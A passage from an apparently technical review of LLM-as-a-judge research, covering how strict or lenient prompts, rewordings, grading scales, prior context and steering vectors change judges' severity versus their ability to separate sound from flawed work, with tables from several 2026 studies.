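| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | +30 to −40 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

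The changes in kappa don't show that the judges got better or worse at recognizing good essays, since severity alone can move it. Rewriting the definition in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) shows by how much. Let r be the correlation between judge and human, s_h and s_j their standard deviations, and d the difference between their averages. Then:

observed disagreement = s_h² + s_j² + d² − 2 × r × s_h × s_j

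expected disagreement = s_h² + s_j² + d²

weighted kappa = 1 − observed / expected = (2 × r × s_h × s_j) / (s_h² + s_j² + d²)

Because d appears only in the denominator, kappa falls as the judge's average moves away from the human average in either direction, even if r stays the same. Kappa also changes if the judge uses more or less of the scale.

The human scores in the Portuguese set had a standard deviation of about 180 points. Suppose a judge's scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores. If the judge's average is 56 points too low, as Sonnet 4.5's was, its weighted kappa is 0.48. If its average is 189 points too low, as Sonnet 4.6's was, kappa is 0.32, even though the judge could rank the essays identically in both cases. The reported kappas are lower because Sunkavalli calculated them for each criterion and then averaged them, but a change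 in severity alone could produce a fall as large as the 0.11 observed.

The other updates fit this explanation. Kappa rose in the two cases where the judge moved closer to the human average and fell in the two where it moved further away. Llama went from 30 points above the human average to 40 points below it. Its severity changed by about 70 points, but its distance from the average and its kappa hardly changed.

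The correlations never fell, and the largest rise was 0.03. Sunkavalli didn't test these changes for significance, so some updates may have improved discrimination slightly. Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest reason not to rely on kappa, since it had a lower kappa than Sonnet 4.5 but a slightly higher correlation. Each update may also have included changes to the software that runs the model, which the audit could not separate from changes to the model.

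The same problem can affect which judge a developer chooses. Llama 3.3 shared the highest weighted kappa of the twelve judges but was only joint ninth by correlation. To test whether severity distorts such rankings, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on each criterion from half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and recalculated the kappas. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029. Randomly reassigning the severity corrections gave a significance threshold of 0.107, so the audit found no reliable reversal. That threshold is more than half the gap between the best and worst kappas in the table, so the test could have missed reversals large enough to matter to a developer choosing between two similar judges.

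### Halo and separate calls for each criterion

Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so high correlations between criteria aren't enough to show a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. Sunkavalli subtracted the scores predicted by a Rasch model from the actual scores and measured how the differences correlated between criteria. For the judges on the Portuguese essays, the correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For the trained human raters of the English essays, they were near zero in one set and 0.26 in another, so the judges seemed at least as prone to halo as people.

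That comparison involved different essays and different criteria. Sunkavalli later had the judges score the English essays on the same criteria as the humans and analysed all the raters together:

| English essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

This time, most judges showed less halo than the human raters. The human raters' halo values had also risen a lot, although their scores were the same, because the Rasch model now included the judges. Halo values from different analyses are therefore not comparable. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because this check took place after the first result was known.

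A judge that scores each criterion in a separate call doesn't see its other scores. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges and 125 essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Rao and Callison-Burch also used separate calls for their main results because they were concerned about halo. In their study, the three models gave lower scores than the humans on six of the seven graded sets, whether they judged one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once, so separate calls don't seem to eliminate harshness.

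Less halo doesn't necessarily mean better discrimination. Training human raters often reduced halo without making their ratings more accurate, and Sunkavalli's result concerns only the correlations between criteria. A more discriminating judge's scores on each criterion would have to match each essay's particular strengths and weaknesses more closely.

Ordinary correlations with human scores are a poor test of whether a judge assesses each criterion separately. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) had GPT-4.1 score language learners' work. Its single overall score had a correlation of 0.93 with the human scores for complexity, while its complexity score had a correlation of only 0.85. If stronger learners tend to be better at everything, a judge can rank them well on one criterion by scoring their work overall.

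### The limits of a fixed prompt

These audits show that severity and ranking ability vary separately across judges, but they compare different models, while a developer who edits a prompt is comparing two sets of instructions for the same model. Sonnet 4.6 is much harsher than Llama 3.3 and ranks essays about as well, but this doesn't predict how Llama 3.3 would score if told to be strict. It might lower every score by a similar amount, detect errors it used to miss, or stop giving any essay a top score.

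*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt measures the randomness of the model's output, and that only a test with different wordings can show how much the instructions matter.

Sunkavalli tested a paraphrased rubric in each language, mainly to see whether the judges stayed in the same order from lenient to harsh. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was 0.89 in Portuguese and 0.56 in English. With 11 judges there are 55 pairs, so about 3 pairs swapped places in Portuguese and about 12 in English. The English result was below the preregistered standard of 0.8. Even a perfect tau wouldn't show that the wording had no effect on severity, because the order would stay the same if the paraphrase made every judge 100 points harsher.

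Changes to the format had larger effects. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score on the Portuguese essays instead of five separate ones, some judges became harsher and others more lenient, with shifts of up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions in their hate speech survey, which made four of their nine models significantly less likely to call comments hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by 46%. This figure measures only severity, because the Rasch model used to estimate it has no slope parameter.

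## Experiments that tell a judge to be strict or reword its prompt

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding a line to an AI grader's prompt telling it to be harsh, as an instructor might do after finding the grader too generous. They used two exams at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. The first was a computer vision exam marked out of 35. Two human graders had independently marked each of 570 students, and the average of their marks served as the correct mark. The AI judges included 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and several closed models, available only through their developers' services.

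Each judge received the question, the rubric, a reference solution and the student's code. The neutral prompt began "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant." The strict prompt replaced that line with three sentences, which called the judge a harsh teaching assistant, told it to give the minimum defensible score to any task that was incomplete or buggy or that departed from the rubric, and ended with "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

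The main measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's mark and the correct one. The two human graders differed from each other by 2.61 marks on average. Under the neutral prompt, the 17 open-weight models had errors of 2.85 to 7.49 marks. Under the strict prompt, all 17 got worse. Fourteen had errors above 8 marks, the limit the researchers set for acceptable grading, and a fifteenth was just under it at 7.92. Three models gave almost no marks, with averages of 0.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B and 0.56 for GLM-4-9B. Larger models were not reliably less affected by the strict prompt.

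The second exam came from a machine learning course with 1,038 students and about 65 marks. On this exam, the same three sentences made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better.

### Why seven judges improved

Under the neutral prompt, most models under-marked the first exam and none over-marked it by more than 1.68 marks, so extra harshness could only hurt. But 15 of the 17 over-marked the second exam. The table gives six examples from the second exam. Bias is the judge's average mark minus the human average.

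| Model | Error, neutral | Error, strict | Bias, neutral | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 11.12 | 5.58 | +10.44 | −1.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.36 | 6.79 | +9.13 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.40 | 5.18 | +3.73 | −3.39 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 4.47 | 8.63 | +1.51 | −8.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.57 | 13.24 | −0.21 | −13.07 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.96 | 17.32 | +8.16 | −17.20 |

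If the strict prompt mainly lowers marks, the most generous judges should improve the most. Habibullah and colleagues tested this by correlating each model's bias under the neutral prompt with the change in its error. Across the 16 models that kept grading, the correlation was −0.73, so the models that over-marked most tended to improve most. They call the improvements calibration, meaning that two errors cancelled out.

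Part of that correlation comes from calculating the change in error as the strict error minus the neutral error. A model that over-marks heavily has a large neutral error, so over-marking and the change in error would be negatively correlated even if the strict errors were unrelated to the neutral ones. As a simpler check, the published biases show that the strict prompt moved the average mark closer to the human average in all seven models that improved, and further from it in all ten that got worse. Mistral-Small-24B marked much too generously under the neutral prompt, but the strict prompt lowered its marks by 25 points when 8 would have been enough.

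So a change in severity explains which models improved. Discrimination may also have changed, but we can't tell from the mean absolute error because it combines the two.

### Whether the ranking of students changed

Rank correlations with the human marks can help here, but Habibullah and colleagues reported them for both the neutral and strict prompts with only one model, Google's inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite.

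| Exam | Prompt | Bias | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Neutral | −1.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Computer vision | Strict | −5.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Machine learning | Neutral | +5.98 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Machine learning | Strict | −7.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The strict prompt made Flash-Lite much harsher without noticeably changing how well it ranked students, except perhaps on the second question of each exam, where the correlation slipped a little. On the first exam, its error rose from 3.34 to 5.75 marks and its rank correlation barely changed. On the second, its average mark fell by almost 14 points while its correlation for the whole exam stayed at 0.88. Similarly, a lenient prompt moved the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias on the first exam from −0.82 to +0.82, while its correlation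 stayed at 0.94.

For five open-weight models, correlations are available only under the strict prompt, so the loss of discrimination can't be measured exactly. The correlation was 0.53 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.25 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Of the three models that had practically stopped grading, one had a correlation close to zero, one had 0.19, and one had a correlation that couldn't be calculated. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B must have ranked students reasonably well under the neutral prompt, because its error was only 3.51 marks, while giving every student the average mark would have produced an error of about six. Under the strict prompt it gave 88% of students zero for the whole exam, so it couldn't rank them against each other. For this model, extreme severity almost certainly destroyed discrimination too.

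### The sentences that caused the damage

The word "harsh" had little effect. When the researchers kept the two instructions about withholding credit and changed only the adjective, to "strict", "rigorous" or "fair", the error varied by 0.94 to 2.15 marks across five models, in no consistent direction. Mistral-Small-24B still had an error of 25 marks when the prompt described it as a "fair" teaching assistant. Two other demanding prompts, which asked for precision but didn't contain those two instructions, each pushed only two of 13 open-weight models over the limit.

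The researchers then tested the two instructions separately on three models, always with the "harsh teaching assistant" opening. These are the errors on the first exam:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Harsh opening only | Plus "minimum score" | Plus "no partial credit" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
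| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

Each instruction was harmful on its own, and the ban on partial credit alone made two of the models give everyone zero. On the second exam, the ban was again the worse instruction for Mistral and Llama, and the "minimum score" instruction was again worse for Qwen.

Banning partial credit is a request for severity, but it also contradicts a rubric that awards marks for each completed step. A judge that obeyed the ban perfectly would disagree with human graders who followed the rubric. The ban was also hard to obey, because the judges had to guess whether a task worked. The researchers had removed all program output from the students' files and ran none of the code.

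### Three patterns of failure

Models with similar errors had failed in different ways. Gemma-3-27B had an error of 11.55 marks without giving anyone zero on the first question, while GLM-4-32B had a smaller error, 9.66, but gave 273 students zero on it. Habibullah and colleagues sorted 19 strict runs on the first exam, two of them by Gemini models, into three groups:

- **Blanket zeroing** (five models): most students who got zero on the first question also got zero on the second.
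- **Selective zeroing** (five models): many students got zero on the first question, but over half of those still earned marks on the second.
- **Uniform severity** (nine models): few students got zero, and marks fell across the board.

Uniform severity is the closest to a pure change in severity. The other two patterns create ties between good and bad work.

In the selective group, some judges gave scores that contradicted their own explanations. The researchers read the explanations from two of these models and found that 20% and 43% of the zeros on the first question came with a list of marks the student had earned. In one case, both human graders gave 12 out of 12 and the judge's own list added up to 10, but the judge returned a score of 0. A developer who uses only the score as a reward would miss these contradictions.

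Removing the detailed list of marks from the prompt increased the error in all five models tested on the first exam, by up to 6.42 marks. On the second exam, the error rose in two models and hardly changed in three. Removing the list should have reduced the error if the problem were a conflict between the list and the ban on partial credit, with the judge following one in its score and the other in its explanation. The cause is still unknown.

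Scoring each rubric item in a separate call didn't reliably help either. Of four models tested this way on 100 students, only GLM-4-32B's error returned to an acceptable level, and Llama-3.1-8B gave zero on every item, as it had on every question. Another fix had each model grade with both prompts, then resolve the differences with the neutral one. This brought errors back to about the neutral prompt's level, but cost three times as much as using that prompt alone.

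### Closed models and fine-tuning

No closed model stopped grading. On the first exam, the strict prompt raised GPT-5.5's error from 2.43 to 4.43 marks, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75. All three were already under-marking, and the prompt made them harsher. On the second exam, the prompt moved GPT-5.5 from 1.23 marks too generous to 1.38 too harsh. Its error therefore hardly changed (3.54 to 3.70), and a developer who looked only at the error would miss the shift.

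Lenient prompts also helped in some cases and hurt in others. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under-marked the first exam by 4.45 marks, and a lenient prompt cut its error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second exam, the same prompt raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30. Flash-Lite had a larger error under the lenient prompt, 17.86, which was the only closed-model result beyond the limit on either exam.

The researchers also fine-tuned five small open-weight models on about 3,900 human-graded answers from the two exams. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. On students not included in the training data, the average error fell from 5.54 to 1.87 marks on the first exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the second. After fine-tuning, three demanding prompts, including the strict one, raised the error by at most 0.32 marks, compared with almost 20 for one of the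 models before fine-tuning. A lenient prompt still added up to 1.81 marks for one model.

For Llama-3.1-8B at least, training did more than correct the judge's severity. Before training, its marks on the first exam had a standard deviation of only 2.1, against 8.0 for the human marks. If both sets were bell-shaped, marks bunched that closely would be off by nearly 5 on average, even with the right average and a perfect ranking. After training, the error was 2.0 and the spread was close to the human one, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.95 with the human marks. Some of the gain may come from using more of the scale, but a judge can't reach that correlation without ranking students very well. However, a judge trained this way barely responds to an instruction to be stricter, so a developer can't use the prompt to adjust its severity.

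### Other strict and lenient prompts

*Beyond Consensus: Downward Bias and Role Asymmetry in Multi-Agent LLM Judges* (2026), which is unrelated to the paper by Jain and colleagues with the same main title, tested how giving judges a strict role affected their scores and rankings. The strict role lowered scores by 0.75 points on Korean essays and 0.61 on news summaries, and both drops were highly significant. It did not significantly change rankings on either task (p = 0.54 and 0.21), though a modest change in either direction remains possible. A lenient role hardly moved the scores (+0.09 and −0.06), so a developer can't assume that "be lenient" will undo "be strict".

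*Represented but misread* (2026) provides the most direct test using d'. Models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the researchers tried to bias them towards one answer, for example by stating what share of the texts were AI-written. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers were not already clustered at one extreme, the criterion always moved reliably, but d' did so in only three, and the average change in d' was 0.10. The stated share also shifted the models' leaning by nearly the same amount for every text, as a pure change of threshold would.

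Across all 72 comparisons, though, d' changed detectably in 28, with no consistent direction. Many of those 28 involved rates near 0 or 1, where estimates of d' are unreliable. Telling a model how common AI text is also differs from telling it to be strict, because the former gives it no new rule for what counts as a flaw.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched four judges from a strict safety rubric to a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Verdicts on ambiguous cases changed more often than verdicts on clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the judges became more lenient, but a count of changed verdicts can't show which rubric separated safe from unsafe cases better.

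A prompt can also make a judge stricter without asking it to be. The longer prompts that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested did this in nine of the ten models. Prompt detail changed the share of errors that were wrong acceptances by 18 percentage points on average, and by 43 points on the answers where nearly all the judge designs agreed.

### Rewordings meant to keep the meaning

If a neutral rewording changes many verdicts, a developer can't attribute every change after a "be strict" edit to the word "strict". *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often neutral rewording changes verdicts, using 25 judges and 880 items that people had already labelled. Each item came with two instructions that meant the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges also answered each version twice, which showed how often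 their verdicts changed when the prompt stayed the same.

The score is the rate of agreement between the two wordings minus the rate of agreement between repeats. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, by 5.7 points when they checked facts, by 4.5 when they picked the better of two responses and by 3.4 when they picked the more relevant of two passages. Several judges came from the same developer, and after allowing for that, only the first two drops were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest difference the researchers considered meaningful.

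Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the drop shrank from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point on the scale.

*JudgeSense* measures how stable a judge's verdicts are when its prompt is reworded, which is neither severity nor discrimination. Agreement between two wordings falls to zero if one of them lowers every rating by a point, just as exact agreement with a human rater would, but it could also fall to zero because the new wording scrambled the ranking. The score also ignores the human labels, so a judge that is wrong in the same way every time gets a perfect result. In the two tasks where judges choose between two texts, severity affects both texts equally, so it can't explain the changes.

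Random inconsistency can also hide the effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and inside an agent program that sent it items in batches of fifty. In the agent program, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The apparent effect of rewording, measured as the gap between these two rates, therefore shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge was less stable on both measures.

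The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one of its wordings reversed the question, so "yes" meant accurate under one wording and inaccurate under the other. A judge that answered both correctly counted as inconsistent. Developers can make the same mistake if they reword a check from "Is the answer correct?" to "Does the answer contain errors?" and compare how often the judge answers "yes".

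*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) studied random inconsistency more closely. Two small OpenAI models compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common one. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced this to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The order of the two answers varied between runs, so some of these differences may come from a preference for whichever answer came first.

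Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the tasks. The majority verdict over 20 runs changed in 5 of 20 cases. The study's estimates of how quickly majorities settle suggest that chance would account for only one or two of those changes, but the sample is tiny. The study had no correct answers to compare against, so it can't show which prompt was better.

Its most useful result for a developer testing a strict prompt is that when the judges scored the same answer repeatedly from 1 to 10, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. A drop from 9 to 8 on one answer could therefore easily be noise, but an average drop of that size over several hundred answers would be clear evidence that the judge had become more severe.

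### Changing the grading scale

A developer may also change the scale, for example from 0–10 to 0–5. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students score 150 items on three scales, with fractions allowed. They compared the average human and model scores using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC), and calculated the average error as a share of the scale.

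| Scale | Human–model ICC | Average error | Agreement among humans (ICC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models match people best on a 0–5 scale. Neither of their measures separates severity from ranking, so the result doesn't show that judges discriminate better on that scale. The students also rescored every item on each scale and agreed with each other least on 0–10, so part of the difference between scales may come from the human scores. The best scale also varied by task. The models matched people most closely on 0–100 for sentence similarity and on 0–10 for chatbot answers, though each of those comparisons used only 25 items.

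ICC and average error can lead to opposite conclusions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the 0–10 scale had the lowest ICC but also the smallest average error. On news summaries, the models' scores correlated fairly well with the human scores but had a much lower ICC, which suggests that much of the mismatch came from how severe the models were or how much of the scale they used.

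## Experiments on surrounding context and internal steering

Adding "be strict" to a prompt changes the judge's instructions, and sometimes the task as well. Other researchers kept the judged item and the request to judge it the same, and changed only the surrounding text or the model's internal state while it worked. Most of these experiments include both sound and flawed items, so they can show whether the change affected the judge's threshold, its discrimination, or both.

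### An earlier check and repair

In many automated pipelines, one model finds mistakes and then fixes them. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether doing this once changes the model's next verdict. They used ProcessBench, a collection of step-by-step mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. The experiment had one arm of 929 sound solutions and another of 929 flawed ones, drawn from the same mix of school and olympiad problems. In the main condition, the judge's context already contained an exchange in which the same model had checked and corrected a different solution. The request that followed was identical, character for character, to the one a judge without this context received.

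Any earlier exchange might affect a verdict, so the experiment needed a control. In the filler condition, the model had instead restated a problem in its own words. The filler was matched in length to the exchange it replaced and didn't mention errors or repairs. Three open-weight judges worked with five wordings of the request, and in all 15 combinations the check and repair produced fewer wrong rejections than the filler, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. These are the results for the main wording:

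| Judge | Wrong rejections without context | Effect of the filler | Effect of check and repair, compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.5% | +1.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.2% | −0.2 points | −3.6 points |
| Ministral-3-14B | 69.1% | −0.3 points | −8.8 points |

The criterion shifted reliably and d' did not, but the test for d' was only half as sensitive. It could have missed a change as large as the one in Qwen3.6-27B. After the check and repair, this judge wrongly rejected 15.7% of sound solutions instead of 18.5%, and caught 90.5% of flawed ones instead of 90.8%. If only its threshold had moved, it should have caught about 88.8%. The published rates imply that d' rose by 0.09, more than the change in c (0.06). This judge may therefore have become more discriminating, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

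A second run, which used only one wording, gives better evidence of a pure threshold shift. In the main experiment, the judges had to answer without reasoning first. When Mazaheri and Mazaheri let the two Qwen models reason, c still moved towards leniency (by 0.09 and 0.06), but the estimated changes in d' were −0.005 and +0.007. The 95% intervals for these changes ran from about −0.08 to +0.09, so a large improvement in d' is unlikely.

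### Whether the extra leniency helped

Without reasoning, balanced accuracy rose in all 15 combinations, and the rise remained significant after correction in six. The gain is real only if the solutions labelled as sound were in fact sound, so one author read 50 of Ministral's wrong rejections. In 41 of them, the judge's objection had no merit. Eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one probably exposed a mistake in the human label. In one case, the judge accepted that 5 trees with 6 lemons a year for 10 years give 300 lemons, but rejected the step over its handling of units.

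Objections to arithmetic and algebra accounted for 97% of the drop in Ministral's wrong rejections, and none of the 21 such objections in the hand check was defensible, so the context mostly removed bad objections. But only one person did the check, and Ministral initially rejected 69% of sound solutions, so leniency could improve its accuracy a lot. With reasoning on, the Qwen models initially rejected only about 6% of sound solutions, and the same shift towards leniency brought no detectable gain in balanced accuracy.

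It is unclear why an earlier repair has this effect, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri don't settle on a mechanism. Ministral's wrong rejections fell by a further 5.6 points when the earlier exchange contained a real error and its correction. Work by Temkit, which they cite, suggests the opposite should happen. In that work, judgments drifted towards the tone of the preceding conversation, so a judge that had just found an error should find more. On the Qwen models, the content of the repair seemed to matter more than the verdict.

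### Explicit primes and future duties

Before the main experiment, Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked whether each judge responded to explicit pressure. They added a sentence stating that such solutions rarely contain subtle errors and that reviewers get more criticism for false objections than for missed errors. It lowered wrong rejections by 13.9 points on Ministral and 4.1 on Qwen3.6-27B, but by only 1.8 on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a drop that could be chance. A strictness prime raised wrong rejections on that last model by 12.3 points. Even a sentence meant as a plain restatement raised them by 6.8 points, so a developer who tests a strict sentence should also test a neutral one. These figures cover only sound solutions, so they can't show whether discrimination changed.

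The 35B model became more lenient after an earlier repair (−3.6 points) than after the explicit request for leniency. Two Gemma models did not respond to any of the three sentences, and Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded them before testing their main hypothesis. On one of them, the earlier repair raised wrong rejections by 1.6 points, so the shift towards leniency is not universal.

Another set of prompts had no earlier exchange and only mentioned a future duty, such as the judge later having to correct the solution itself. On the two Qwen models, these sentences significantly lowered d' in 13 comparisons and significantly raised it in none. On Ministral, one such sentence raised d'. A sentence about what happens after the verdict can therefore make a judge worse at telling sound work from flawed work, even without mentioning standards.

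The judges didn't seem to be avoiding work. Qwen3.6-27B wrongly rejected sound solutions about 3 points more often when told it would have to make a repair only if it reported an error than when it had to make the repair either way. A judge trying to save effort would have reported fewer errors in the first case.

### Longer accounts of checking

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues varied the assistant's account of its own checking while keeping the recommendation and customer reviews the same. The account was either absent, a four-step summary, or a longer version with a separate step for each of the user's requirements. In the longest version, the assistant also claimed to have re-examined one particular requirement. For flawed recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed, so the claim was false.

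The false claims didn't fool the judges, which kept catching the flaws. These are the combined results for all five judges when the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described:

| Account of checking | Accuracy | Wrong rejections | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 0.75 | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| One step per requirement | 0.70 | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
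| Same, plus a claim of re-examination | 0.70 | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The shift in c is convincing, but the steady d' is weak evidence that the judges' ability stayed the same, because the judges caught almost every flaw. Each row includes about 285 verdicts on flawed recommendations. The published rates imply that the judges missed four flaws in the first row and none in the third. If they had missed one flaw in the third row, its d' would have been about 2.3 instead of 2.66.

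The figures for individual judges are even less stable. The published values of c imply that Qwen3-next-80b, the most susceptible judge, caught all 57 flaws both without an account and with the longest one, so its corrected d' fell from 2.2 to 0.7, as calculated earlier. Gemma-3-27b's corrected d' rose from 1.9 to 2.2 because it missed three flaws without an account and none with the longest one.

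Neither change means much, because a perfect score can't distinguish a judge with no discrimination from one with a d' of about 2. A judge with a true catch rate of 95% would catch all 57 flaws about one time in twenty by luck, and if it also rejects 96% of correct recommendations, it has no discrimination at all. A judge with the same rejection rate but a true catch rate of 99.99% would also score 57 out of 57, and its d' would be about 2.

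The judges' explanations show more clearly than the counts that the judges could still find the flaws. In 98% of the correct rejections, the judge named the requirement that the restaurant actually failed, and this share hardly changed as the accounts grew longer. A judge that rejected everything by reflex couldn't have done that. But when a judge rejects 96% of sound work, a reward based on its pass/fail verdict reflects little of this ability.

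### What labels on the evidence changed

Adding restaurant names to the reviews was an easy fix for part of the problem. Without the names, about 60% of the wrong rejections included the complaint that the judge couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. This complaint disappeared once the names were added. With the longest account, wrong rejections fell from 96% to 65% for Qwen3-next-80b, from 58% to 30% for Gemma-3-27b and from 75% to 54% for MiniMax-m2.5.

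Chen and colleagues describe this as the threshold moving back towards neutral. The change could equally reflect better discrimination, since the labels gave the judges information they had lacked. For Qwen3-next-80b, the published c implies that corrected d' rose from 0.7 to 2.0, though the ceiling makes these figures unreliable too.

Even with labelled reviews, wrong rejections rose with the length of the account, from 5% to 30% for Gemma, from 26% to 54% for MiniMax and from 25% to 65% for Qwen. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the model treated a requirement as violated because no review positively confirmed it. Length alone doesn't explain the trend, since most of the increase came between the four-step summary and the detailed account, and the even longer final version brought no further increase. Two Claude Opus models showed no clear trend with or without labels.

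A developer can't rely on a judge's stated confidence to catch these mistakes. Qwen3-next-80b reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Chen and colleagues calculate that the extra severity from the detailed account is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is about fifteen times as bad as rejecting sound work.

### Steering every verdict in the same direction

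Researchers can also make a judge stricter without changing any text. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each position in its input and output. Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to those states.

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such vectors for judges that check mathematical solutions paragraph by paragraph. They had a judge check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times and kept the solutions on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. To get the strictness vector, they averaged the judge's hidden states just before it discussed the faulty step, separately for correct rejections and wrong acceptances, and subtracted the second average from the first. They built a leniency vector from sound solutions in the same way.

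When Zhou and colleagues applied a single vector to every solution, reducing one kind of error made the other more common. On one set of problems, the best strict setting reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong acceptances by a third, and the best lenient setting reduced its wrong rejections by more than half. Moving a threshold produces the same kind of trade-off, but steering did more than change verdicts. In one example, the unsteered judge repeated a faulty algebraic step and approved it, while the steered judge redid the algebra and found the mistake.

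Steering had a similar effect on a model that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, derived a vector from emotional scenes without damaged buildings and used it to push the model towards fear. The model then flagged 75.7% of unsafe buildings, up from 27.0%. The published measures imply that false alarms also rose, from 0 to about 10 of the 28 buildings that weren't in the unsafe category. The criterion fell by 1.5 and d' by 0.5. The size of the drop in d' is uncertain because there were only 65 buildings and no false alarms at the start, but there is no sign that d' improved.

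Dong and colleagues steered models towards calling external tools. Steering raised Mistral-24B's tool use from 37% to 55% of cases and moved its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell by 3 points. They then trained models to imitate their own steered versions, which made the shift permanent without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy improved in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too eager.

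### Choosing the direction for each solution

Zhou and colleagues avoided much of the trade-off by choosing a steering direction for each solution. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to estimate from the judge's hidden states how likely a solution was to be correct. They applied the strictness vector when the estimate was low, the leniency vector when it was high, and neither when it was in between. They also skipped positions where the hidden state already pointed in the chosen direction.

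The table shows results on one set of competition problems. The "critical" prompt told the judge to be as critical as possible and to recalculate and reflect on each step. The steered judges used this prompt too.

| Judge | Setup | Errors located | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Basic prompt | 14.5% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt | 18.0% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt and probe | 21.5% | 69.2% |
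| Qwen3-8B | Basic prompt | 58.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt | 66.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt and probe | 68.7% | 86.9% |

With the same critical prompt, the smaller judge located a few more errors but rejected far more sound solutions, while the larger judge located more errors and rejected fewer sound solutions. A plausible reason is that the larger model could use the instruction to recalculate, while the smaller one mostly followed the instruction to be critical. The prompt contained both instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

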